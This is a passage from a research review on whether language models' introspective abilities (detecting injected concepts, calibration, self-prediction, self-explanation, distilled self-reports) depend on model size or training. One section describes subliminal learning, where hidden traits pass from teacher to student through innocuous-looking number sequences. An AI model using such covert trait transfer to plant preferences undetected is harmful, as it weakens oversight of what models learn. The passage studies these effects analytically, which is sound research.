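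These results are consistent with Lindsey's finding that the most capable Claude models did best, but they give little reason to attribute their better performance to size.

### Training as the rival explanation

Post-training can greatly change the results without changing a model's size. The clearest evidence comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which tested Gemma3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B before and after post-training. Its main measure is the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that reports detections equally often on injection and control trials scores zero. The base version of Gemma3-27B often reported detections on control trials and scored −2.7 points, while the post-trained version scored +38.2.

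OLMo's published checkpoints, saved after each training stage, show that the change happened during preference training. The model scored −11.5 after the previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, and +9.8 after preference training, and its false positive rate fell to almost zero.

A score well below zero is odd, because a model that notices nothing should score about zero. This may be partly because the grader counted incoherent replies as "no". If a model says "yes" by default and injections garble some of its replies, its detection rate will then fall below its false positive rate.

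The researchers also compared their own preference training on 5,000 ordinary pairs with other ways of using the same replies.

| Training | Detection minus false positives | Injections detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preference training | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another method that compares the two replies | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| Preference training applied directly to the base model | +8.4 | 2.4% |
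| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Imitating only the worse replies | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| Preference training with better and worse swapped | −21.8 | 1.0% |

Imitating good replies did not help, and the subject of the replies made less difference than the method. Training on any single category, such as mathematics, gave a positive score, from +3.8 for safety to +14.9 for multilingual text.

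The standard method, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model in training, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. For a better reply w and a worse reply l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(β · m), where m = log[π(w) / π₀(w)] − log[π(l) / π₀(l)]

Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and m measures how far training has shifted the model toward the better reply. The constant β sets how quickly the loss falls as m grows. When m is 10, the loss is 0.31 with β = 0.1, so training continues to increase m. With β = 0.5 the loss is only 0.007, so further training has little effect and the model stays closer to where it started.

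OLMo scored +5.8 with β at 0.01, +14.4 at 0.1 and −0.3 at 0.5. So one training setting can determine whether a 32-billion-parameter model appears able to detect injected concepts. Developers of closed models rarely publish such settings, so a gap of 10 or 15 points between two of their models is weak evidence about the effect of size.

Preference training explains only part of the official Gemma3-27B model's score of +38.2. When the researchers applied DPO to the base version, its best score was +4.6. Google's recipe must include something else that matters, such as other data or further training stages.

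### Whether training removes the need for size

The evidence that training matters comes from models with 27 and 32 billion parameters. It shows that size alone is not enough, but it does not show that the same training could give a much smaller model the ability. The Llama-1B in the six-model comparison had already been post-trained and still failed.

Five models between these sizes improved after being trained to affirm that they have some functional counterpart of internal states, including one with 8 billion parameters and one with 9 billion. The gains were largest in Gemma3-27B and Qwen2.5-14B and smallest in OLMo-3.1-32B, the largest of the five. Size was therefore a poor predictor of improvement between 8 and 32 billion parameters.

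The evidence for the two explanations also comes from different tasks. Hahami and colleagues tested whether models could locate an injection, while the training experiments tested whether they could detect one. A model can learn to locate injections without any post-training, as the base version of OLMo 3 32B did in Rubin and colleagues' test. Rubin and colleagues also cite Fornasiere and colleagues' finding that OLMo models learn during pre-training to locate random noise in their activations.

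One way to reconcile these results is that pre-training teaches a model to use traces of a disturbance, while preference training teaches it to answer "no" reliably on ordinary trials, without which a "yes" carries no information. This would fit the weak gate in Gemma's base model, but nobody has tracked both tasks through every training stage of a single model.

### What a clean test would need

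A clean test would compare several sizes of one model family, all trained the same way, on both sides of the suspected threshold. Every model should use all its parameters for each token, to avoid the problem with mixtures of experts. The task should be one where a bias toward answering yes cannot improve the score. On yes-or-no questions, *Introspection or entropy* found a strongly positive net signal in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and a strongly negative one in a Qwen model with 32 billion, which is hard to interpret as an effect of size.

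No published study appears to meet all these conditions. Rubin and colleagues come closest. They gave the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3 the same localization task, with injections at similar relative depths and strengths scaled to each model's activations. They chose the best setting on two sets of trials and measured accuracy on a third, to keep luck from inflating the peak scores. But they concentrated on the larger model and plotted the smaller one's answers without giving the numbers. They also tested only two sizes, both well above 3 billion parameters, so they could not have located a threshold near the one that Hahami and colleagues propose.

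Even in this family, "the same training" could mean the same total number of tokens or the same number per parameter. The published checkpoints imply that the main stage of pre-training used similar totals, about 5.9 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 5.5 trillion for the larger one. That is about 850 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 170 for the larger one. A test that equalized tokens per parameter could give a different result.

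Gemma 3 offers a wider range, with five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, though researchers would first have to check how much the training differed between sizes. They could run the localization task on every size before and after post-training, recording accuracy and the score for each possible answer. They could then give each base model the same preference training and test yes-or-no detection with matched control questions. If the smallest models' scores did not shift at any injection layer or strength, and the training that helped larger models did not help them, that would be good evidence for a minimum size.

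The amount of computation is manageable. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used about 30 hours of processor time to run their 24 prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and 21 hours on Qwen2.5-72B, and every Gemma 3 model is less than half the size of either.

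## How other forms of self-knowledge change with size

Detecting an injected concept is only one form of self-knowledge. A model might also be able to tell which questions it can answer, predict how it would respond to a prompt, or identify what led it to a decision. Each ability could depend on size differently, so a model too small to detect injected concepts may still be large enough for research on other abilities.

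### Knowing which answers are right

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. An early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted.

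A model can be well calibrated without introspection. *Me, Myself, and π* objects that calibration tests mix knowledge about the world with knowledge about oneself. A model can recognize that a question about an obscure treaty is hard without using information about its own state, and another model might estimate the first model's chances of answering correctly equally well from the same question.

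More recently, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and rate their confidence as high, medium or low. The models were right 57.3% of the time with high confidence, 58.1% with medium and 67.8% with low. Models rarely chose "low", and the figures pool models that may have used the labels differently. These results are a reason to doubt such labels, but they do not show how calibration changes with size.

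Small models' internal estimates may also be more accurate than their stated confidence suggests. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) reviews earlier findings that models' stated confidence clusters at high values and multiples of five. If larger models use the scale better, they will look better calibrated even when their internal estimates are no more accurate.

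### Predicting its own behaviour

A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about properties of answers they had not yet given. For example, a model that would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" should say that the second letter of its answer would be "o". The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

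Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 26.4% to 48.5%, and GPT-3.5 from 16.3% to 37.3%.

Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally more capable. The models could not predict properties of long outputs such as stories. GPT-3.5 had weaker results, which might suggest that capability matters, but OpenAI has not published that model's size, and the smallest model of known size in the study had 70 billion parameters.

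*Me, Myself, and π* tests self-prediction without fine-tuning. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- name a particular word in the reply the model would give to a prompt;
- predict which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning step by step;
- identify which of several similar prompts produced one of its replies;
- guess a secret word from clues that it wrote itself.

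On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the scores did not rise with size above 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7%, Qwen3-235B 65.1% and Hermes 4 405B 55.8%. These models differ in training as well as size.

The results of two of the tasks are also hard to interpret. Every model scored above 90% on the clue game, which any model with a good vocabulary can play. Scores for identifying the prompt ranged from 36% to 61%, but the paper describes five options in one place and shows a prompt with three in another. Guessing would score 20% with five options and 33% with three, so the lowest scores could be close to chance.

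The ethical dilemmas provide the most interesting result. The researchers compared three sets of probabilities for the two options: the model's choices after reasoning (p), its prediction of those choices, and its immediate answer without reasoning. They measured the distance from p to another distribution q with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

If the model chooses option A 80% of the time after reasoning, a prediction of 70% has a divergence of about 0.03, while an immediate answer that gives each option 50% has a divergence of about 0.19. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer than its immediate answers to the choices it made after reasoning.

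The researchers looked for a mechanism in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model. They used Qwen3-8B only for the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. When the model had to predict its later choice, one of its late layers spread attention more evenly over the prompt. Copying this attention pattern into a run where the model answered immediately reproduced 23.9% of the change in its preference.

The researchers suggest that the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the instruction to predict may make the model analyze the dilemma more carefully without using any knowledge of itself. The prediction prompt is also longer, and the extra length alone could spread attention. A useful control would be to have the model predict another model's choice with a prompt of the same length.

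The benchmark included no open model with fewer than 32 billion parameters, so neither study shows whether a small model can predict itself better than another model can predict it.

### Judging its own language

Knowledge of language allows a more direct test, because researchers can read a model's preferences from the probabilities it gives to sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, measured these preferences in 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. This is a separate study from the temperature experiments described in the first section. For two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, the direct preference is

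direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If the log-probabilities of "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" are −20 and −24, the model's preference for the correct sentence is 4. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better and measured the difference in log-probability between the answers "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the sentences.

A match between a model's answers about grammar and its probabilities is not enough to show introspection, because most models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences and also label them grammatical when asked. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the probabilities of a very similar model. The most similar models they compared were copies of OLMo 2 that had started training from different random values.

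More similar models predicted each other better, but after adjusting for this, a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A second experiment, in which models chose the next word of a text, gave the same result. It included random word sequences with no right answer, so shared knowledge of correct answers could not have hidden an advantage.

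Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters judged grammar more accurately through their probabilities than when asked, while the reverse was true of larger models. Larger models' answers also more closely matched the probabilities of large models, both their own and those of other large models. Researchers who compared each model's answers only with its own probabilities could mistake this general improvement for growing self-knowledge.

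The range of sizes makes it unlikely that the negative result comes from using small models. Song and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction when they analyzed only models above 70 billion parameters. They had copies trained from different starting values only at 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they had to compare less similar models at larger sizes. That should have made an apparent advantage easier to find. The result does not cover closed frontier models, which Song and colleagues accept might do better.

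Their method also raises a doubt about Binder and colleagues' result. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and GPT-4o may have been poorly suited to learning Llama's habits. Comparing two copies of one model, trained from different starting values, would reduce this problem.

### Explaining its own decisions

The clearest measurements across sizes concern explanations. Mayne and colleagues asked a model for a decision and an explanation, then changed one or two details of the case. Five other models tried to predict its new decision with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as income, diabetes and moral dilemmas. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

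gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%. The largest possible improvement was 28.8 points, so the gain was 10.3 / 28.8, or about 36%. Results for the two open families were:

| Parameters (Qwen 3 / Gemma 3) | Qwen 3 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B / 1B | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| 1.7B / none | 15.8% | – |
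| 4B / 4B | 24.2% | 36.5% |
| 8B / none | 29.2% | – |
| 14B / 12B | 33.9% | 33.7% |
| 32B / 27B | 35.6% | 34.9% |

The gain rose with each increase in size in Qwen 3 but levelled off by 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3. The eight closed models scored 27% to 35%, with no clear trend. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayne and colleagues conclude that size matters only up to a modest level of capability.

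Explanations from the smallest models also misled all five predictors more often, in 15.1% of cases for Qwen3-0.6B and 12.9% for Gemma3-1B, compared with 7.4% and 6.2% for the largest models in those families. The effect of explanations also varied by subject. On moral dilemmas, explanations from every Gemma model made predictions worse, and the 12-billion-parameter model had a gain of −30.4%.

A model might produce a useful explanation through general reasoning about the case, without privileged access to its own decision-making. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation was better in all five families, by 1.7 points in Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 in GPT-5. The other families included reasoning models, whose explanations could draw on reasoning they had already written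 out. Gemma 3 did not write out reasoning, so written reasoning cannot account for its advantage.

These comparisons used the three most capable models in each family. When the researchers included the smaller models, the average advantage rose from 3.0 to 4.0 points in Qwen 3 but fell from 1.7 to 0.8 in Gemma 3. If these are simple averages, the three smallest Qwen models had an advantage of about 5 points and Gemma3-1B had a disadvantage of about 2. These estimates are rough because the set of substitute explanations also changed. They don't consistently show that the advantage grows with size.

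The advantage may not come from introspection either. Every substitute explanation came from a model in another family, so Mayne and colleagues did not rule out the effect of similarity that Song and colleagues found. A sibling model might explain Qwen3-8B's decisions as well as Qwen3-8B does. A simple test would be to replace Qwen3-8B's explanations with Qwen3-14B's.

### Rating its own mood

Martorell and Bianchi studied how models rate their own "emotive states", which the researchers define as directions in a model's activations, without claiming that the model feels anything. They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in 40 conversations of ten turns each. After each turn, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9 of, for example, how happy it was. They compared this rating with how far the model's activations during its previous reply pointed from "sad" toward "happy".

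The written ratings hardly varied, so the researchers averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. A model that gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40% has an average of 7.4. If the probabilities change to 51% and 49%, it still writes "7", but the average rises to 7.49.

The table shows R², the share of variation in ratings that the internal measure accounts for, assuming only that ratings rise with the measure.

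| State | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Interest | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Focus | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Impulsivity | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

Scores for wellbeing and interest increase greatly with model size, but scores for focus and impulsivity do not. The low scores for focus and impulsivity may partly reflect poor measurement, because the researchers developed their internal measures on the 3-billion-parameter model. Steering the 8-billion-parameter model along the impulsivity direction moved its rating the wrong way. Model family also mattered, with an R² for wellbeing of 0.76 in Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.11 in Gemma 3 4B.

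High values do not necessarily show introspection, because a cheerful conversation could affect both the activations and the rating, and another model reading the transcript might give the same rating. Steering changed the ratings while the conversation stayed the same, which is better evidence that the ratings depend on the activations. But this evidence has the same weakness as the risk vectors described earlier, because the steered model might rate anyone as happier.

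### Noticing changes to its own weights

Models can also fail to report a permanent change that affects all their processing. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights with less precision, for example in 4 bits (16 possible values) instead of 16 bits (65,536). In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B whether they were quantized and how many bits their weights used.

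None of the models could reliably tell whether they were quantized, even after seeing text they had generated. Qwen3-8B said it was quantized more often in its 4-bit versions, but the results varied widely between quantization methods. A simple classifier could distinguish the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions almost perfectly from their activations after the first quantized layer. From the generated text, it was right less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

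Izawa and colleagues then trained one adapter per model to work with all three of its versions. All four models learned to report their precision perfectly when quantized with the method used in training. When quantized with other methods, the 8-bit models always answered "16-bit". The adapters had learned to recognize the traces of one method rather than quantization in general.

The failure was similar at 8, 27 and 32 billion parameters, so moving from a small model to a mid-sized one did not solve the problem. The study did not test larger models.

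### Where a small model is enough

Small models are adequate for studying self-explanations from about 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3 and 8 billion in Qwen 3. At these sizes, their explanations are about as useful as those of closed models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama is also suitable for studying ratings of wellbeing and interest, and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 for studying reports of trained-in behaviour. Models with about 1 billion parameters are poor choices for studying explanations or mood ratings.

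Without special training, small models have not shown privileged knowledge of their own grammar or the ability to recognize quantization, so they are not suitable for studying how either ability works. The larger open models tested did no better, so size alone is not a reason to prefer them. Small models can still help researchers study why information in the activations does not reach the answer.

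The evidence here does not settle how calibration changes with size in current models, or whether a small model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Researchers could test self-prediction with two copies of OLMo 2 7B that started training from different random values. They would train both on the same examples of the first copy's behaviour, then compare how well each predicts that copy's behaviour on new prompts. Repeating this with the 13-billion-parameter version would show whether any advantage the first copy has grows with size.

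## Whether distilled self-reports describe the student or the teacher

Frontier models give the best reports of their internal states, and small models are the easiest to analyze internally. A researcher might try to combine these advantages through distillation, which trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The researcher would train an 8-billion-parameter model on a frontier model's reports about itself, then trace how the small model produces similar reports. Unlike a model trained to report its own perturbed states, this student would learn from labels that describe another model. It might learn only to imitate its teacher's reports, in which case a circuit found in the student would explain the imitation and not how a model reports its own states.

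### The disagreement test

Suppose the student and teacher behave the same way on 800 of 1,000 items. A student that perfectly imitates its teacher's reports will still be right about itself on those 800.

| Student | Reports that fit the teacher | Reports that fit the student | Reports that fit the student, on the 200 items where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitator | 100% | 80% | 0% |
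| Perfect self-reporter | 80% | 100% | 100% |

A score of 80% could pass for good self-knowledge, so only the 200 disagreements can distinguish the two students. If d is the share of items where the models differ, s the share of those where the report fits the student, and t the share where it fits the teacher, then

score for itself − score for the teacher = d × (s − t)

If the two models differ on 20% of items (d = 0.2), and on those items 60% of the student's self-reports match the student (s = 0.6), 30% match the teacher (t = 0.3) and 10% match neither, the gap across all items is only 6 points. The more alike the two models are, the more items a researcher needs to find enough disagreements.

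### A student that drifts away from its labels

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ran this test with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher instead of a larger model. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of how it behaved before the training. The training also changed that behaviour, so the finished model differed somewhat from the one the explanations described.

In the main task, the model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The researchers ran the original model with and without the hint and recorded how its answer changed. They then trained it to report this change when asked what would happen if the hint were removed. In two other tasks, they asked it whether an instruction affected its moral verdict on a Reddit post, and whether the role assigned to a user affected its refusals.

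The training minimized

L = E[−log p(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x))]

The first term rewards the correct explanation e for a question q about the model's behaviour. The second, a behavioural regularizer, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalize the trained model, p, when its ordinary answers y to inputs x move away from those of the original model, p₀. The weight λ was 1 in the main experiments.

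When the trained and original models' behaviour required different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fit its own behaviour 79% of the time on hints, 82% on moral verdicts and 63% on refusals. On hints, its explanations matched its own behaviour in about 88% of cases and the original model's in 78.5%. By the formula above, a gap of that size means the required explanations differed on at least 12% of the roughly 1,400 test questions, so the 79% is based on about 170 questions or more. The untrained model, shown a few examples, gave the right explanation only 14% to 18% of the time.

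Without the regularizer, the result reversed, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one. The trained model's behaviour also drifted much further from the original's. Late in training on the hint task, its pair of answers (with and without the hint) matched the original's about 54% of the time, compared with 86% with the regularizer. The unregularized model shows the problem that critics of distillation fear, because its reports mostly describe the model as it was before training.

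The trained model's behaviour might have become easier to explain. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the trained model's behaviour and explanations. The copy predicted the trained model's explanations 78.5% of the time, well below the trained model's own 88%. The copy also explained itself better than it explained its teacher. This experiment is the closest the study comes to ordinary distillation, although teacher and student started from the same weights.

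The model also correctly explained behaviour that the labels didn't cover. While learning to explain its use of hints, one version of the model also learned fixed answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. It later correctly explained 90.5% of its behaviour on those questions. A version that had not learned those answers predicted the same behaviour only at chance.

The advantage for the model's own behaviour also appeared in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, so it does not require a large model.

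### Whether explanations use the same internals as behaviour

The researchers used activation patching to look for a shared mechanism. They took two questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the model's answer to one question but not the other. They then copied the activation at one layer and token from one run into the other, both when the model was answering and when it was explaining. The effect of each patch was

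effect = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

If the target run scores 2, the source run 10 and the patched run 6, the effect is 0.5. Across layers and tokens, the effects on answers correlated with the effects on explanations at 0.89 in the regularized model, 0.53 in the unregularized one and 0.20 in the original.

Training with the regularizer therefore made both outputs depend on activity in the same places. But an activation carries many kinds of information, and two sets of attention heads could read different parts of it. The evidence was also weaker when the researchers compared explanations with the model's answer without a hint. Patches then had related effects only when they went from a question where the answer would change to one where it would not.

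A simpler process could account for part of the 79%. When asked what it would answer without the hint, the model can ignore the hint and answer the question, which gives its own answer rather than its teacher's. This shortcut might also help explain the reversal, because without the regularizer, almost all the drift was in answers given with the hint, and the shortcut does not predict those answers. The shortcut cannot fully explain the results, because the regularized model was also good at saying whether its answer would change at all. A useful control would be to ask the trained model how a different model's answer would change. If it gave its own answer again, it would be solving the question rather than describing itself. Guo and colleagues do not claim that their models have metacognitive awareness.

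### How closely the labels must match the student

The proposal depends on labels from a different model, which the study also tested. It replaced some or all of Qwen3-8B's labels with labels describing Llama-3.1-8B, while the regularizer kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. Even with only Llama's labels, the trained Qwen's explanations matched its own behaviour better than that of either original model, but the match to its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%.

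Another experiment controlled the agreement directly by rewriting the labels at every training step so that a chosen fraction matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% matched, the model's explanations fit its own behaviour better than the original model's. At 60% or less, both scores collapsed.

The figure of 70% is specific to the second experiment's set-up and doesn't give a general minimum for distillation. Llama's labels started at 53% agreement and still worked, but they follow the consistent behaviour of a real model, while the rewritten labels were wrong at random. The second experiment also used a learning rate five times as high, because at the usual rate the wrong labels did little damage.

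The model's advantage in explaining itself also depends on factors other than its agreement with its labels. Raising the learning rate widened the advantage even though it made the model drift further from its labels. With low-rank adapters, the advantage was absent up to rank 80 and appeared at rank 96 and above. Rank-1 adapters, which are convenient for analysing reports of trained-in behaviour, would therefore probably be unsuitable here.

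Guo and colleagues did not use a frontier model as the teacher. A frontier model can answer more questions correctly than an 8-billion-parameter student and may respond to hints differently, so agreement between the two could be well below 53%. Researchers can measure this agreement before any training by giving both models the same questions with and without hints.

### Similar models describe each other better

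An earlier paper from the same group, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), compared how well different models learn to describe one fixed target, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers inserted features of Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time, into an explainer model's input as if each were a word, and trained the explainer to say what kind of text activates that feature. They also tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in the training data.

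In the table, similarity is how closely the explainer's activations match the target's on the same text. A language model scored the feature descriptions against reference descriptions. The score for whole activations is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real pattern of activity and the pattern predicted from the description.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Features | Whole activations |
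|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | – | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |

The 70-billion-parameter relative described the smaller model less well than the smaller model described itself, especially on whole activations. Part of the difficulty was converting between the two models' activations. The larger model's residual stream holds 8,192 numbers and the smaller model's holds 4,096, so the researchers had to add a conversion layer. For the figures in the table, they first fitted this layer to align the two models' activations. When the layer started from random values instead, the score for whole activations was only 12.6.

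Li and colleagues interpret the results as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, a separate release, did as well as the target. The feature results fit an advantage for models similar to the target at least as well as an advantage for the target itself. Song and colleagues raised the same objection about judgments of grammar. An assistant version of Gemma 2 9B described the base model's features better than the base model did (57.1 against 43.5), while Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5 on the same features.

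The hint task needs no translation because the explainer reads only text. When both models were trained on explanations of Qwen3-8B's behaviour, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Each model explained its own behaviour better than the other model did, but the two are too different to tell from these results whether a close relative would have done just as well.

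These experiments scored every explanation against the target as it was before training, so they could not show whether an explainer had begun to describe its own new behaviour. They also had a large model explain a small one, whereas distillation would train a small model on reports about a large one. If similarity between explainer and target matters as much in that direction, a small student might describe its frontier teacher poorly and still not describe itself.

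### Whether hidden traits pass to a different model

Distillation would be more promising if training on a teacher's text also transferred some of the internal states behind it. This can happen in subliminal learning. For example, a model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues (2025) reliably found this effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B.

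Subliminal learning largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this finding by Cloud and colleagues, along with later evidence of weaker transfer between model families. In the paper's own experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was instructed to love cats and wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers. A Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had a single training run.

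Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, much as a steering vector would. Adding the same direction to another copy of the model helps it predict the teacher's numbers, so training pushes the student to learn that direction. Undoing the student's shift along the learned direction removed more than half of its new preference. Different models represent "cat" in different directions. Steering OLMo-3-7B with its own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, so training would not push it to learn them.

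A small student never shares starting weights with its frontier teacher, so it is unlikely to inherit the teacher's internal states this way. Traits may still transfer through self-reports, since these are written in ordinary language, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites evidence that traits pass between model families more readily through natural language than through numbers. But a student can pick up a preference or a style without acquiring the mechanism that let its teacher report an internal state.

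A student that shares a base model with its teacher may also learn the teacher's steering vector. Blank and colleagues found that this happened even when the vector was random. If a copy of the student wrote the training reports while researchers injected the concept "bread", the student might learn the bread vector itself and lean toward bread on every trial. Using many concepts should reduce the problem, since no single direction would be present in all the data.

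The training method also matters. In these experiments, subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank adapters, not with full training, which changes all the weights. In Guo and colleagues' study, the advantage for the model's own behaviour needed full training or high-rank adapters. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but both results are reasons to prefer full training for a student that is meant to describe itself.

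### Distilling stated confidence

Confidence is a simple self-report that shows how much a student depends on the source of its labels. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and state its confidence. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer will be right from the hidden state just before it. They then replaced the stated confidence in the written answers with the probe's estimate and trained the base version of Qwen3-14B on the result. The student needs no probe when it answers new questions.

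They measured expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If half the answers have 90% confidence and 60% accuracy, and the other half have 50% confidence and 40% accuracy, the ECE is 0.20.

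| Source of the student's confidence labels | ECE, questions like those in training | ECE, three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No student (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Original model's stated confidence | 0.159 | 0.522 |
| Share of its sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 |
| Probe, for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 |
| Probe, averaged for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 |

The student trained on stated confidence inherited nearly all of its teacher's overconfidence. Its training lacked the extra weight that the other students' training put on the confidence score, but the probe-trained student's error on the other datasets was still only 0.129 without that weight. Each student's confidence was also closest to the source it was trained on. On the quarter of answers where stated confidence most exceeded the probe's estimate, the probe-trained student was within 0.16 of that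 estimate on average, while the student trained on stated confidence was 0.59 away.

One result suggests that the student can use its own states, though the results so far look like imitation. Sampled accuracy, the share of sampled answers that were right, estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe did, but training on it produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that a student can learn to express what its hidden state encodes, but can only memorize the rest question by question. Results from two hybrid sets of labels support this. Labels that ranked the training answers as the probe did, but took their values from sampled accuracy, gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other datasets. Labels with the probe's values and the ranking from sampled accuracy gave 0.233, no better than sampled accuracy alone.

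These results do not settle whether the student reports its own state. The student comes from the same family as its teacher and can presumably answer many of the same questions, so confidence copied from the teacher would often be right for the student too. The disagreement test would use questions that only one of them can answer. Researchers could also shift the student's hidden state along the direction the probe reads and check whether its stated confidence changes.

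The difference would be larger with a frontier teacher. If the teacher answers 80% of the questions correctly and states its confidence accurately, its average confidence is 80%. A student that answers only 50% correctly but copies those statements will be overconfident by 30 percentage points on average. A probe trained on the student's own answers would avoid this problem, but its labels would no longer come from the more capable model.

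*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) identifies another way in which distillation distorts uncertainty. Standard distillation trains on one sampled reply per prompt, so if a teacher would report a detection in 6 of 10 samples, the student gets a single yes or no. Cui and Pei found that individual students became less varied in their outputs, while students trained separately still differed considerably from one another. Averaging k replies reduces the noise in proportion to 1/k. For research on mechanisms, this is a reason to train several students and check that the same components matter in each.

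### The missing injection experiment

No published study appears to have distilled a larger model's introspective reports into a smaller one and then tested the student with concept injection. Training on the teacher's transcripts alone probably wouldn't teach the student to detect injections, because the text of the prompt is the same with and without one. Suppose the teacher matches Claude Opus 4.1's result in Lindsey's experiment (20% success and no false positives). If half the transcripts come from injection trials, about 10% report a detection, and nothing in the prompts indicates which ones. A student trained only on these transcripts would claim a detection about 10% of the time whether or not a concept had been injected, for a net score of zero.

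Researchers would have to inject the corresponding concept into the student's activations while it learned the teacher's reply, so that the student had something to report. The student would need its own vector for each concept, computed the same way as the teacher's. Half the training trials would have no injection, and in 80% of the injection trials the student would learn to deny an injection that had taken place. Researchers could drop the trials with false denials, but the remaining replies would be little more than correct labels in the teacher's wording, and the method would closely resemble ordinary detection training.

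The disagreement test would then need new concepts on which the teacher and student differ. Claude Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice", while Gemma3-27B did best with concrete things such as garlic. If a Gemma student trained on Claude's replies still detected garlic more often than justice, its reports would depend on its own activations. If it detected the concepts Claude had detected, the researchers would have to check that the training set had not contained more examples of those concepts.

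## Whether a mechanism found in a small model holds in a larger one

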